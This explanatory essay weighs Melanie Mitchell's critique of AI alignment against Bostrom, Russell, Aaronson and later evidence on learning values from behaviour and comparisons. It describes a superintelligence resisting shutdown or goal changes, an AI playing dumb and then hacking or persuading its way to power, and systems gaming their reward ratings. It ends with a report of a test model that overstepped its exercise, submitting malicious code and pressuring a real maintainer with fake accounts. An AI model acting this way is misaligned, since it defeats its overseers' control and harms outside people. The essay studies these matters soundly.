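# Melanie Mitchell's critique of AI value alignment in Quanta Magazine (2022) and the replies to it

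## What did Mitchell's essay argue, and against whom?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people actually want or value. Many who work on it believe failure could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the view of intelligence behind that belief. She explained why in her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, published on December 13, 2022.

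Her first example is DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on the old Symbolics Lisp Machine on which she learned to program. When something she typed produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would guess what she had been trying to do. A surprising share of the guesses were right. In another example, a programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba began driving backward, which met both conditions but presumably didn't stop it from hitting the furniture.

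Mitchell and the alignment researchers agree that people give machines such as the Roomba ambiguous or mistaken instructions and want the machines to do what they meant. They disagree about what this implies for far more intelligent machines.

### The case for catastrophe

Mitchell's two main targets are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide public. Both men use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whether or not the goals are good. Russell's definition, which she quotes, is roughly that an entity is intelligent if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. On that definition, a poisoner can be as intelligent as a doctor. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses the word in nearly the same way, for skill at prediction,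 planning and fitting means to ends. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Bostrom's argument rests on two theses from the 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system might be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote that matters for Mitchell's critique, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible and does not infer that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence the goal its makers intended.

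The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Mitchell's summary includes survival, self-improvement and resources. Unfortunately, she leaves out keeping one's present goals, which explains why the makers of a badly designed superintelligence might not get a second try, since the machine would do less for its current goal if it let them change it.

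The paperclip maximizer combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives an early version, in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a goal system and end up with a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. This step assumes orthogonality, so someone who thinks that any really intelligent mind would see through such a goal will reject it. The next step is instrumental convergence, in which the machine works out that it will make more paperclips if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, if it becomes more intelligent, and if it controls more matter and energy.

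Neither thesis shows that a superintelligence could get the world's resources, even if it wanted them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists separately the premise that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to control everything on earth, including humans. The only other step needed is that a goal about paperclips gives the machine no reason to spare anyone. People might get in its way, and their bodies contain matter it could use. So the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

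Limiting the number of paperclips would not obviously help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them as long as it had no better use for those resources.

Mitchell quotes Russell's claim in *If We Succeed* (2022) that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

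### Her six claims

Mitchell accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises. She writes that anyone who believes that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, that people could insert any goal into a superintelligence, and that it would then do anything to reach that goal will come to the same conclusion as Russell. She therefore disputes the premises, after first criticizing the methods that alignment researchers hope will help. Her argument can be divided into six claims.

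1. Human values depend on context. Her example is truthfulness. She counts it a major problem that large language models (AI systems trained to predict text and then trained further to answer and act) cannot tell truth from falsehood. Yet people sometimes want an assistant to hold the truth back, to protect someone's privacy or safety or to avoid an insult, and they would struggle to write down all the cases.
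2. The most promising technique, by many alignment researchers' own account, has mastered nothing so subtle. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. Mitchell's examples of its successes are video games and a robot's backflip. The writer Brian Christian thought it no great stretch from "backflip" to "helpfulness" or "kindness", and she thinks he underestimates the distance.
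3. A machine must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach it ethical ones. Mitchell regards this as the most important open problem in AI.
4. A superintelligence without common sense is implausible. Most discussions of alignment, she writes, imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task and still remains "oddly mechanical".
5. Goals develop along with intelligence. In people, intelligence is bound up with values, a sense of self and a particular society. A generally intelligent machine would probably acquire its goals through an upbringing of its own, and engineers could not easily insert them.
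6. Without a broad scientific theory of intelligence, nobody can even define the alignment problem, much less solve it.

Mitchell's support for these points is uneven. She illustrates the point about truthfulness with cases that any reader can check against experience. The point about upbringing rests on the human mind alone, plus the failed predictions of AI researchers who believed in a "pure intelligence", and she hedges it accordingly ("In humans, at least").

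### What her opponents had written

Mitchell says Bostrom also assumes that researchers would soon create a superintelligence, but his book does not assume this. He reports surveys of experts whose combined median estimates gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thinks these estimates give too little probability to later dates. He writes that even for 2100, a 10% chance of still having no such machine seems too low. He does expect the next step, from human level to superintelligence, to happen quickly, and he gives this higher odds than the experts, whose combined estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

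Mitchell could point to Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on the early date. In the 2003 paper, he wrote that the prospect deserved serious thought even from someone who saw only a small probability that it would happen soon. Russell, writing in the same year as Mitchell, denied that general-purpose AI was close. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had guessed in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years.

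Mitchell tells her readers that alignment researchers distrust inserted goals and turn to IRL for that reason, but not that Russell is one of those researchers. His line about catastrophe describes what would happen under the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to work out how to achieve that objective. Russell calls that model a mistake. He wants machines that stay uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from what people do. He also lists as open problems several of the obstacles that Mitchell raises: people act irrationally (the loser of a chess game did not prefer to lose), their preferences change with experience, and a machine that serves many people has to weigh their preferences against one another.

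Bostrom does not seem to describe a machine without common sense. His book describes human-level machines as having it, and according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on a later chapter, his AI understands what its makers meant but has a different goal.

Mitchell also writes that, to many outsiders, alignment looks like a religion, with revered leaders, unquestioned doctrine and a potentially all-powerful enemy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) had already quoted the technology writer Jaron Lanier calling the whole argument "really about religion". As evidence, Mitchell cites Scott Aaronson's blog post *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), which divides the field into "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was then spending a year at the AI company OpenAI, counts himself as Reform.

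He opens the post by answering the comparison to religion that Mitchell cites him to support. He grants it some truth but replies that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. An airplane, he says, is rather like the ancient dream of Icarus, except that airplanes exist. His second reply is a joke that a religion with a thriving Reform branch must by now be large and established. Mitchell mentions the branches but omits the airplane argument.

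Aaronson later conceded more in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an alignment podcast. He said that early alignment research had struck him as almost a form of theology, because researchers were reasoning about a being far more intelligent than themselves, with no mathematical theory or data they could use to find their errors. He did not mean this as an insult, and he thought that language models had begun to provide the data. His complaint is better than Mitchell's because it identifies a fault that researchers could fix.

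The Reform branch also takes the danger seriously. Mitchell quotes Aaronson's view that AI in the hands of bad people will pose existential risks well before any AI that schemes on its own. In the comments under his post, he put the chance of human extinction within the next century at one in six or more. He thought that if it happened, AI would more likely than not have played a part, though he considered misuse far more likely than the paperclip story. Mitchell describes a "culture war" between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about superintelligence, and Aaronson fits neither side. He wanted safety research on existing systems because he saw few other ways to find out which ideas work.

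Aaronson does disagree with the Orthodox about how easily an AI could gain power. He argues that a hostile AI would need a stable electricity supply, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied under the post that a smart enough AI would get all this fairly easily, by playing dumb and then using persuasion or hacking. Aaronson answered that he saw "tremendous difficulties" there. Mitchell doesn't challenge the premise that an AI could gain this power, although the paperclip story depends on it.

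### Harder to align, or less dangerous?

Mitchell claims that kindness and truthfulness depend on context, that IRL has come nowhere near capturing them, and that machines lack the necessary concepts. If so, alignment is harder than its optimists suppose. But she also claims that a superintelligence would have common sense and would develop its own values as people do, which would make the paperclip catastrophe less likely than Bostrom supposes. A reader may fairly wonder whether she wants the field to work harder on alignment or worry less about it.

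Mitchell's views don't contradict each other, because they concern different machines. She doubts that kindness can be taught to the systems of 2022 and their near successors, while her doubts about the paperclip scenario concern a general intelligence that nobody had built. Someone can believe both that present machines lack human concepts and that no machine could become superintelligent without first acquiring them, along with much else that is human.

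A machine can do great damage without being intelligent in Mitchell's rich sense. Bostrom's book describes the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when a program selling a large block of futures contracts treated heavy trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Much of that volume came from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth, but the selling program sped up in response, and for a few minutes the US stock market was down by a trillion dollars. Bostrom adds that these programs were not very intelligent and that he fears something else. The case is still awkward for Mitchell, because if machines lack the concepts behind human values, that is a reason to worry about every powerful system that falls short of superintelligence.

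Mitchell's claim about upbringing is also less reassuring than it sounds. Goals that develop in a society need not be good, as the goals of tyrants show. And if engineers cannot easily insert a goal, they cannot easily insert a harmless one, which is close to what Bostrom already allowed in his footnote. To get from "goals develop" to "catastrophe is unlikely", Mitchell would need the further premise that a machine that grew up among people would come to care about them, and she gives no argument for it.

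Mitchell's demand for a theory of intelligence also creates problems for her own argument. If nobody can define the alignment problem until such a theory exists, nobody can be very sure that goals and intelligence develop together, since the theory would have to settle that too. Just before making the demand, she quotes Russell's rule that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. She objects that there can be no solution without the theory. But having to develop the theory first makes the solution take longer, so by Russell's rule the work has to start sooner.

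## Can a machine learn values that depend on context?

Mitchell's doubts about teaching kindness to a machine are partly doubts about IRL. She credits IRL with the backflip, but it came from a different method, which AI companies now use to train chatbots. Her argument is weaker against that method than against IRL.

### Learning from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores the situations a machine can get into, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to the best possible for that person's purposes, and looks for a reward function that would give such behaviour a high score. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving as an example. Nobody can list everything a good driver cares about,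 or decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, so engineers record human drivers and have the machine estimate how much each consideration matters.

More than one reward function always fits a person's behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function fits if, in every situation, the action the person took leads to at least as much future reward as any alternative. A function that gives zero to everything fits, because it makes no action better than any other. Many sensible functions fit too. Someone who walks to the same café every morning may like the coffee, the walk or the barista, and a machine that watched her for a year might not find out which until something changed, such as the café moving.

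Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by rules of thumb, preferring functions under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin and functions with small rewards in few places. These preferences are reasonable, but the observed behaviour gives no evidence for them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the ambiguity remains even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They also show that changes in context can resolve it for one class of problems, if the observer sees how the same rewards lead to different actions in sufficiently different environments.

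For large problems, Ng and Russell treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed. The machine learns only the weights, so someone has to supply the features. This is the more serious limit for Mitchell's purposes, because if no feature records that a listener's father has just died, the machine can't learn from observation to speak to her differently.

### Learning from comparisons

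In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognize but can't demonstrate. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg. They had a person watch pairs of clips of its attempts, each clip a second or two long, and pick the better one in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function that fit these choices, while Hopper trained on the latest version of the function and produced new clips to compare.

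The network needs a way to get from rewards to choices. If clip A has a total reward of a, and clip B a total of b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of one point, and 88% with a gap of two. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network's rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

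Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but for most of their standard tasks they used contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. In the video game Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless identical volleys.

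Mitchell's label for this work is defensible, since Christiano and colleagues themselves say that one could see it as a special case of a cooperative form of IRL. But the difference affects one of her objections, that people often behave in ways that contradict their values. This is a serious problem for a machine that learns from what people do, but a smaller one for a machine that learns from what they choose when they compare two options, because someone who lies to his friends can still pick out the more honest of two answers.

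Engineers were also able to take Christian's step from "backflip" to "helpfulness". In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell herself describes how companies have workers choose the best of several chatbot responses, then train the system further on those choices, aiming to make it "helpful, honest, and harmless".

### When people don't want the whole truth

Comparisons alone don't solve the problem of context. Adding invented numbers to Mitchell's example of truthfulness shows why. An assistant can give a frank answer or a tactful one. In 80% of situations, people prefer the frank answer by 90 to 10. In the other 20%, perhaps because the person asking is grieving, they prefer the tactful answer by 90 to 10.

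Suppose the reward function receives the two answers but no information about the situation. The frank answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of all comparisons, which the formula converts into a lead of about one point. Because the frank answer always scores higher, a system that maximizes this reward will give it every time, even in the fifth of situations where most people prefer the other answer. More feedback wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 74% more precisely.

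If the reward function receives the situation as input and can distinguish the two kinds, it can learn to score frankness about 2.2 points above tact in one kind and about 2.2 points below it in the other. The system can then always choose the response most people prefer, though it will still disappoint one person in ten because people disagree.

The 90-to-10 splits are made up, but people do change how much they tell each other. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) takes its human baseline from an experiment in which people chose what to say while trying to be informative, kind or both. Researchers estimated that the speakers gave information a weight of 0.49 when trying to be informative, 0.37 when trying to be kind and 0.36 when trying to be both.

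This supports Mitchell's claim that a machine needs concepts before it can learn values. A machine can't learn that grief calls for tact if it can't tell grief from idle curiosity, and the same goes for danger, insult and secrecy. But the arithmetic shows only that the machine must distinguish the situations that people would distinguish, not that its concepts must otherwise be humanlike or that they are especially hard to acquire.

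### Does uncertainty help?

An early objection from the alignment side was that IRL had never been the field's favourite approach, and that Mitchell had perhaps failed to distinguish it from Russell's cooperative version. It is hard to establish how many researchers favoured IRL. The second point is plausible, because the passive observer she describes is the kind of machine Russell's group had already criticized.

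In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, find two faults in plain IRL. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee can end up wanting coffee itself, when it should learn that she wants coffee. Second, people who do a task efficiently are poor teachers. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and updates its beliefs as the game goes on. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to teach.

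In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that initially treated all preferences as equally likely would then estimate that she values paperclips at about 0.75, and would make 90 of them. Those would be worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, even though that pair is worth 0.02 less to her, as long as the robot takes it as a sign that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each.

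The cooperative approach addresses Mitchell's worry about inserted goals better than her worry about concepts. An assistant that isn't sure whether someone wants frankness can ask. But its uncertainty helps only if it already has roughly the right concepts, because that uncertainty covers only the reward functions it considers possible. If none of them distinguishes grief from curiosity, the assistant will become increasingly confident in whichever one fits best overall and will stop asking.

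### Whose values?

Mitchell also says it isn't clear whose values machines should learn. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, relayed Russell's reply to the magazine's readers in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell says that nobody he knows in the field wants to put one universal set of values into a machine. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and he sees no obstacle in principle to billions of separate models, since Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. When people's preferences conflict, he says, somebody has to make tradeoffs, whether an AI system or the United Nations. He adds that a simple machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utility would automatically respect people's differing values, because its choices would reflect the preferences of whoever they affected.

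In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks that if a machine learns values from people, someone must still decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to include people who are manifestly unethical. He also thinks that what people do or believe can't settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. He doesn't expect agreement on the true morality, so he wants fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

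I think Gabriel has the stronger argument. Adding up utilities is itself a contested moral theory. Russell seems to abandon it in the same reply, when he says that your right to life trumps someone's religious belief in killing you "every time". If utilities were simply added up, enough believers would outweigh you. Still, Russell does answer the charge that he wants to impose his own values, and his approach would catch many mistakes that don't involve deep moral disagreement.

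### What language models know about context

In 2022 Mitchell could say that no method had mastered anything as subtle as kindness. Since then, researchers have tested how well language models know what people find acceptable in different situations. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, crying and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, and they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating.

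GPT-4.5 missed the average rating by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people did. Three later models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each beat at least 96% of the people. The comparison slightly favoured the models, since they had to predict the average while the people gave their own ratings, so someone who sincerely finds laughter on a bus rude counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are mostly reports of a shared norm. Even allowing for the models' advantage, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can't handle context, because the models had to rate the same behaviour differently in different places.

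All four models misjudged mumbling at the movies, rating it below 2. People gave it a middling 4.0, presumably because it's the considerate way to talk there. GPT-4.5 also rated reading in church as rather inappropriate, perhaps because it didn't account for people reading hymns and scripture there.

The models do much worse across cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, though they did better on kissing and flirting. When the researchers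 named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Prompts in local languages helped only modestly. These findings are a difficulty for Russell's idea of billions of separate models of people's preferences, at least if language models are to supply them.

The evidence is less favourable to models on Mitchell's own example, white lies, than on bus etiquette. *TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether models understand white lies in conversation, and reports that even the best models tested did worse than people, particularly at grasping the emotional motive. It also raises the question of whether anyone should want an assistant that tells white lies, which Mitchell doesn't quite address. Models can also respond to context that shouldn't matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier findings that trivial changes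 in formatting can alter a model's moral judgements.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

A good score on a test doesn't show how a model arrived at its answers. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that one of its researchers and others from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in Nature that current tests can't prove moral competence. Mitchell had been making much the same complaint about tests of abstract reasoning.

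In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as numbers, against 73% for people who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When o3 had access to programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

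In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid. A moral rule could fail in the same way. An assistant might learn to be tactful whenever someone mentions a funeral, and then be evasive with an undertaker who wants a straight answer about prices.

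There are reasons to be cautious about the 27%. The people never saw the number codes, so the codes couldn't have misled them, and the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers. The gap also reversed in one condition, when o3 saw pictures and could use tools. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, so its grid score understated how often it found the intended rule.

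Newer evidence is mixed. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids each. The best model tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver with an independent 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the models seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. Inside the models, puzzles clustered more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concepts like "inside and outside". All the models tested had publicly downloadable weights, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

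In The Yale Review, Mitchell concludes more broadly that these systems have a "jagged" intelligence, meaning that they do very well on some problems and fail strangely on similar ones. Some of her evidence is becoming outdated. She cites tests in which models did worse on school arithmetic after researchers added an irrelevant remark about the size of some kiwis, but she admits that AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Her older example of a network that judged skin lesions partly by whether the photo contained a ruler supports her conclusion better, because that network was highly accurate and would still have been dangerous in a clinic without rulers.

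Her second claim, that the available technique had mastered nothing so subtle, was fair about IRL in the strict sense, but it is now a weak argument against Christian, since learning from comparisons did extend from backflips to helpfulness. Her third claim holds up better. Concepts do have to come first, but language models learned far more of them from text than her essay would lead one to expect, enough to predict American manners better than most Americans. A model that can predict when people want tact may still not be tactful, however. The main worry left from the third claim is that a shortcut that agreed with people's judgement in every test can suddenly stop agreeing with it in unfamiliar situations.

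## Would a machine that understands us also do what we mean?

Mitchell argued in 2019 that a machine intelligent enough to understand people would also restrain itself. She was replying to Russell's new book *Human Compatible* and his op-ed in The New York Times. Her own op-ed in the same paper, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, discusses one of his examples, in which a superintelligent climate control system has the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

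Nearly everyone would resist a machine that tried to reduce carbon dioxide by wiping out humanity. To succeed, it would have to predict what governments, armies and frightened families would do, and keep ahead of them all. That takes a great deal of knowledge about people. It would be strange if a machine with that knowledge failed to understand that whoever asked for less carbon dioxide also wanted to survive.

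Mitchell goes further, arguing that a generally intelligent machine's pursuit of its objectives would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires. She already believed, as she would later argue in the Quanta essay, that intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self. She suspects, though she admits she can't prove it, that people are capable in so many situations because of the biases and emotions they usually consider defects. If she is right, nobody could build Russell's climate system, because whatever enabled it to outwit humanity would also make it reconsider its plan.

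Mitchell borrows a supporting argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might be just as cut off from the arithmetic in its own circuits. If so, it wouldn't combine a person's breadth with a computer's speed and precision. This barrier may be real, but a language model can easily get around it by writing and running a short program when it needs an exact sum, much as a person would use a calculator.

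In the same op-ed Mitchell forecast that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". She added, correctly at the time, that the best machines were far below human level in all but fairly narrow domains, such as chess and Go. Seven years later that is plainly false. AI systems solve long-standing problems in mathematics, write complex software and work through long tasks without supervision. Mitchell acknowledged much of this progress in The Yale Review in June 2026, but she doesn't think these systems understand the world as people do, since they have no body, no self and no concern about consequences. By that standard her forecast is still open, and it could stay open however much machines can do. Russell's warning depends on what machines can do, and by that standard "centuries" looks badly wrong and "many decades" doubtful. Mitchell can fairly point out that others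 have overestimated the pace of progress. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and ten years later there is a shortage of them.

### One word, two meanings

Russell and Mitchell debated in 2021 on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. The motion was that the quest for true AI is one of "the great existential risks of our time", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Mitchell said it would be a mistake to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to finish some simple task, because it would lack common sense that even humans have. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, which is the orthogonality thesis. He also said that nobody knows how to write down in advance everything people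 care about.

The Computing Community Consortium, a body of computer scientists on whose council Mitchell sat, reports that Russell compared AI with a fixed objective to King Midas, who turned his food and family to gold. A system built to maximize clicks on a web page likewise treats the rest of the world as if it didn't matter. Ovid's version strengthens the comparison, because the god understands Midas's mistake and is sorry he didn't ask for something better, but grants the wish anyway.

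*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a 2021 commentary on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, suggests that the two meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals. Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful, a quality people sometimes see in a responsive dog or horse. Ordinary English allows both uses. A corporation that pursues a short-sighted goal very effectively is powerful, but not everyone would call it intelligent. The commentary concludes that the debaters should have dropped the word and asked whether a system with the first quality but not the second would be dangerous.

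In her op-ed, Mitchell claims that nobody could build a highly capable machine without also making it considerate, because the same faculties produce both. This is a factual claim that may be wrong, but the commentary gives her too little credit by treating her argument as only a dispute over the word "intelligent." Such a dispute would not weaken Russell's argument, because his hypothetical climate-control system could eliminate people whether or not they called it intelligent.

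One reader's comment under the post gets closer to the real dispute. The reader grants that a capable AI would have a good chance of distinguishing what people say from what they mean when it follows their instructions. Chatbots now do this quite well, and nobody expects one to answer a question about carbon dioxide by planning to exterminate people. But the AI wouldn't necessarily correct mistakes in the goals its training gave it, just as a person can learn that his parents wanted him to have different goals and still keep his own.

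### The audience votes

Mitchell returned to the Munk Debates in Toronto on June 22, 2023, this time on stage. She and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, supported it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) names Mitchell and LeCun the winners and records a swing of three points towards them, which would leave about 64% in favour. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a Global Nerdy blog post, puts the swing at four points, and in another account support fell to 61%. The voting system apparently broke down at the end of the evening, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. It isn't clear how many people replied, and a change this small could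 come entirely from differences in who did. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing can't show that, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

We could learn little about Mitchell's objection from even a perfect count, because she and LeCun opposed the motion for different reasons. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, LeCun called the safety of AI "just another engineering problem", like the safety of turbojets. He thought people would eventually build superhuman systems and make them subservient. Mitchell said that AI systems had no agency and no desires. She thought the only plausible route to catastrophe was a person using AI to do harm, and she doubted that too, because societies have many layers of institutions and technology that protect them from sudden shocks. She also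 said that she couldn't possibly predict AI 500 years ahead. That is reasonable, but the motion set no date, so it was a reason to be unsure about the motion rather than to reject it.

Mitchell's argument also changed. In 2019 she said that a generally intelligent machine would have values that would restrain it, but in 2023 she said that existing machines want nothing. The two views are compatible, since they concern different machines. The second is much less reassuring, because a machine with no values of its own has no social judgement to temper how it carries out a task.

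### Knowing and caring

The most important reply from the alignment side, after the 2023 debate, was that "common sense" covers both knowing how the world works and what people find acceptable, and being motivated by that knowledge. Mitchell's op-ed treats the two as inseparable, but some people have the first without the second. A successful con artist knows very well what his victims would think of him, and may understand trust better than they do. Russell's climate system could likewise know that everyone would object to its plan, and it would need to know this to prepare for their resistance.

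On this view, the op-ed misidentifies the danger. A machine can understand its instructions and still be dangerous if its goal covers carbon dioxide but leaves out people. Russell writes that the machine "believes the solution" is to remove the people, which sounds as though it has misread its instructions, and Mitchell answers that a really intelligent machine wouldn't make that mistake.

Mitchell could reply that the con artist lacks concern for his victims but shares nearly all other human values. He wants money, fears prison, enjoys winning and learned about people by growing up as one of them. His example shows that a mind can cope in a human world without one of these values, but not that a machine that started with none of them could. People may predict one another as fast as they do because they feel some of what others feel. A machine that had to work all of this out without sharing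 those feelings might keep making mistakes, which would make it bad at manipulating people as well as a bad friend.

If that is how competence works, Mitchell has a point, but the evidence is mixed. Language models are worse than people at grasping the emotional motives behind white lies, as she might expect. Yet they learned from text to predict American manners better than most Americans do, without being brought up and, by her own account, without caring. Her argument also needs shared feelings to guarantee that one creature will act on what another wants, and they don't. People share hunger and fear with chickens and understand fairly well what chickens want, yet keep billions of them in cages.

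Alignment researchers have since disagreed about how much this knowledge helps. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that it makes one part of alignment easier than some had expected. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, had treated specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as a hard problem. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already do this about as well as most people in ordinary cases, and that anyone could consult it. He didn't claim that this solved alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and others there replied that they had never expected an advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. They had expected the difficulty to lie in making the AI pursue those values, not in making it able to predict them.

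MIRI's distinction is right, but Barnett's observation still has value. Engineers can use a model that can judge outcomes to provide the reward for training another model, or to block actions it rates as bad. Nobody could do that with the systems of 2016. But a system trained this way learns whatever earns a good rating. Where the ratings are mistaken, or the model giving them lacks information about what happened, the system may learn to earn good ratings without producing good outcomes.

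### An attack on a real person

A test that went wrong in July 2026 bears directly on this argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well advanced models can hack, with open internet access and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*, 2026). It asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

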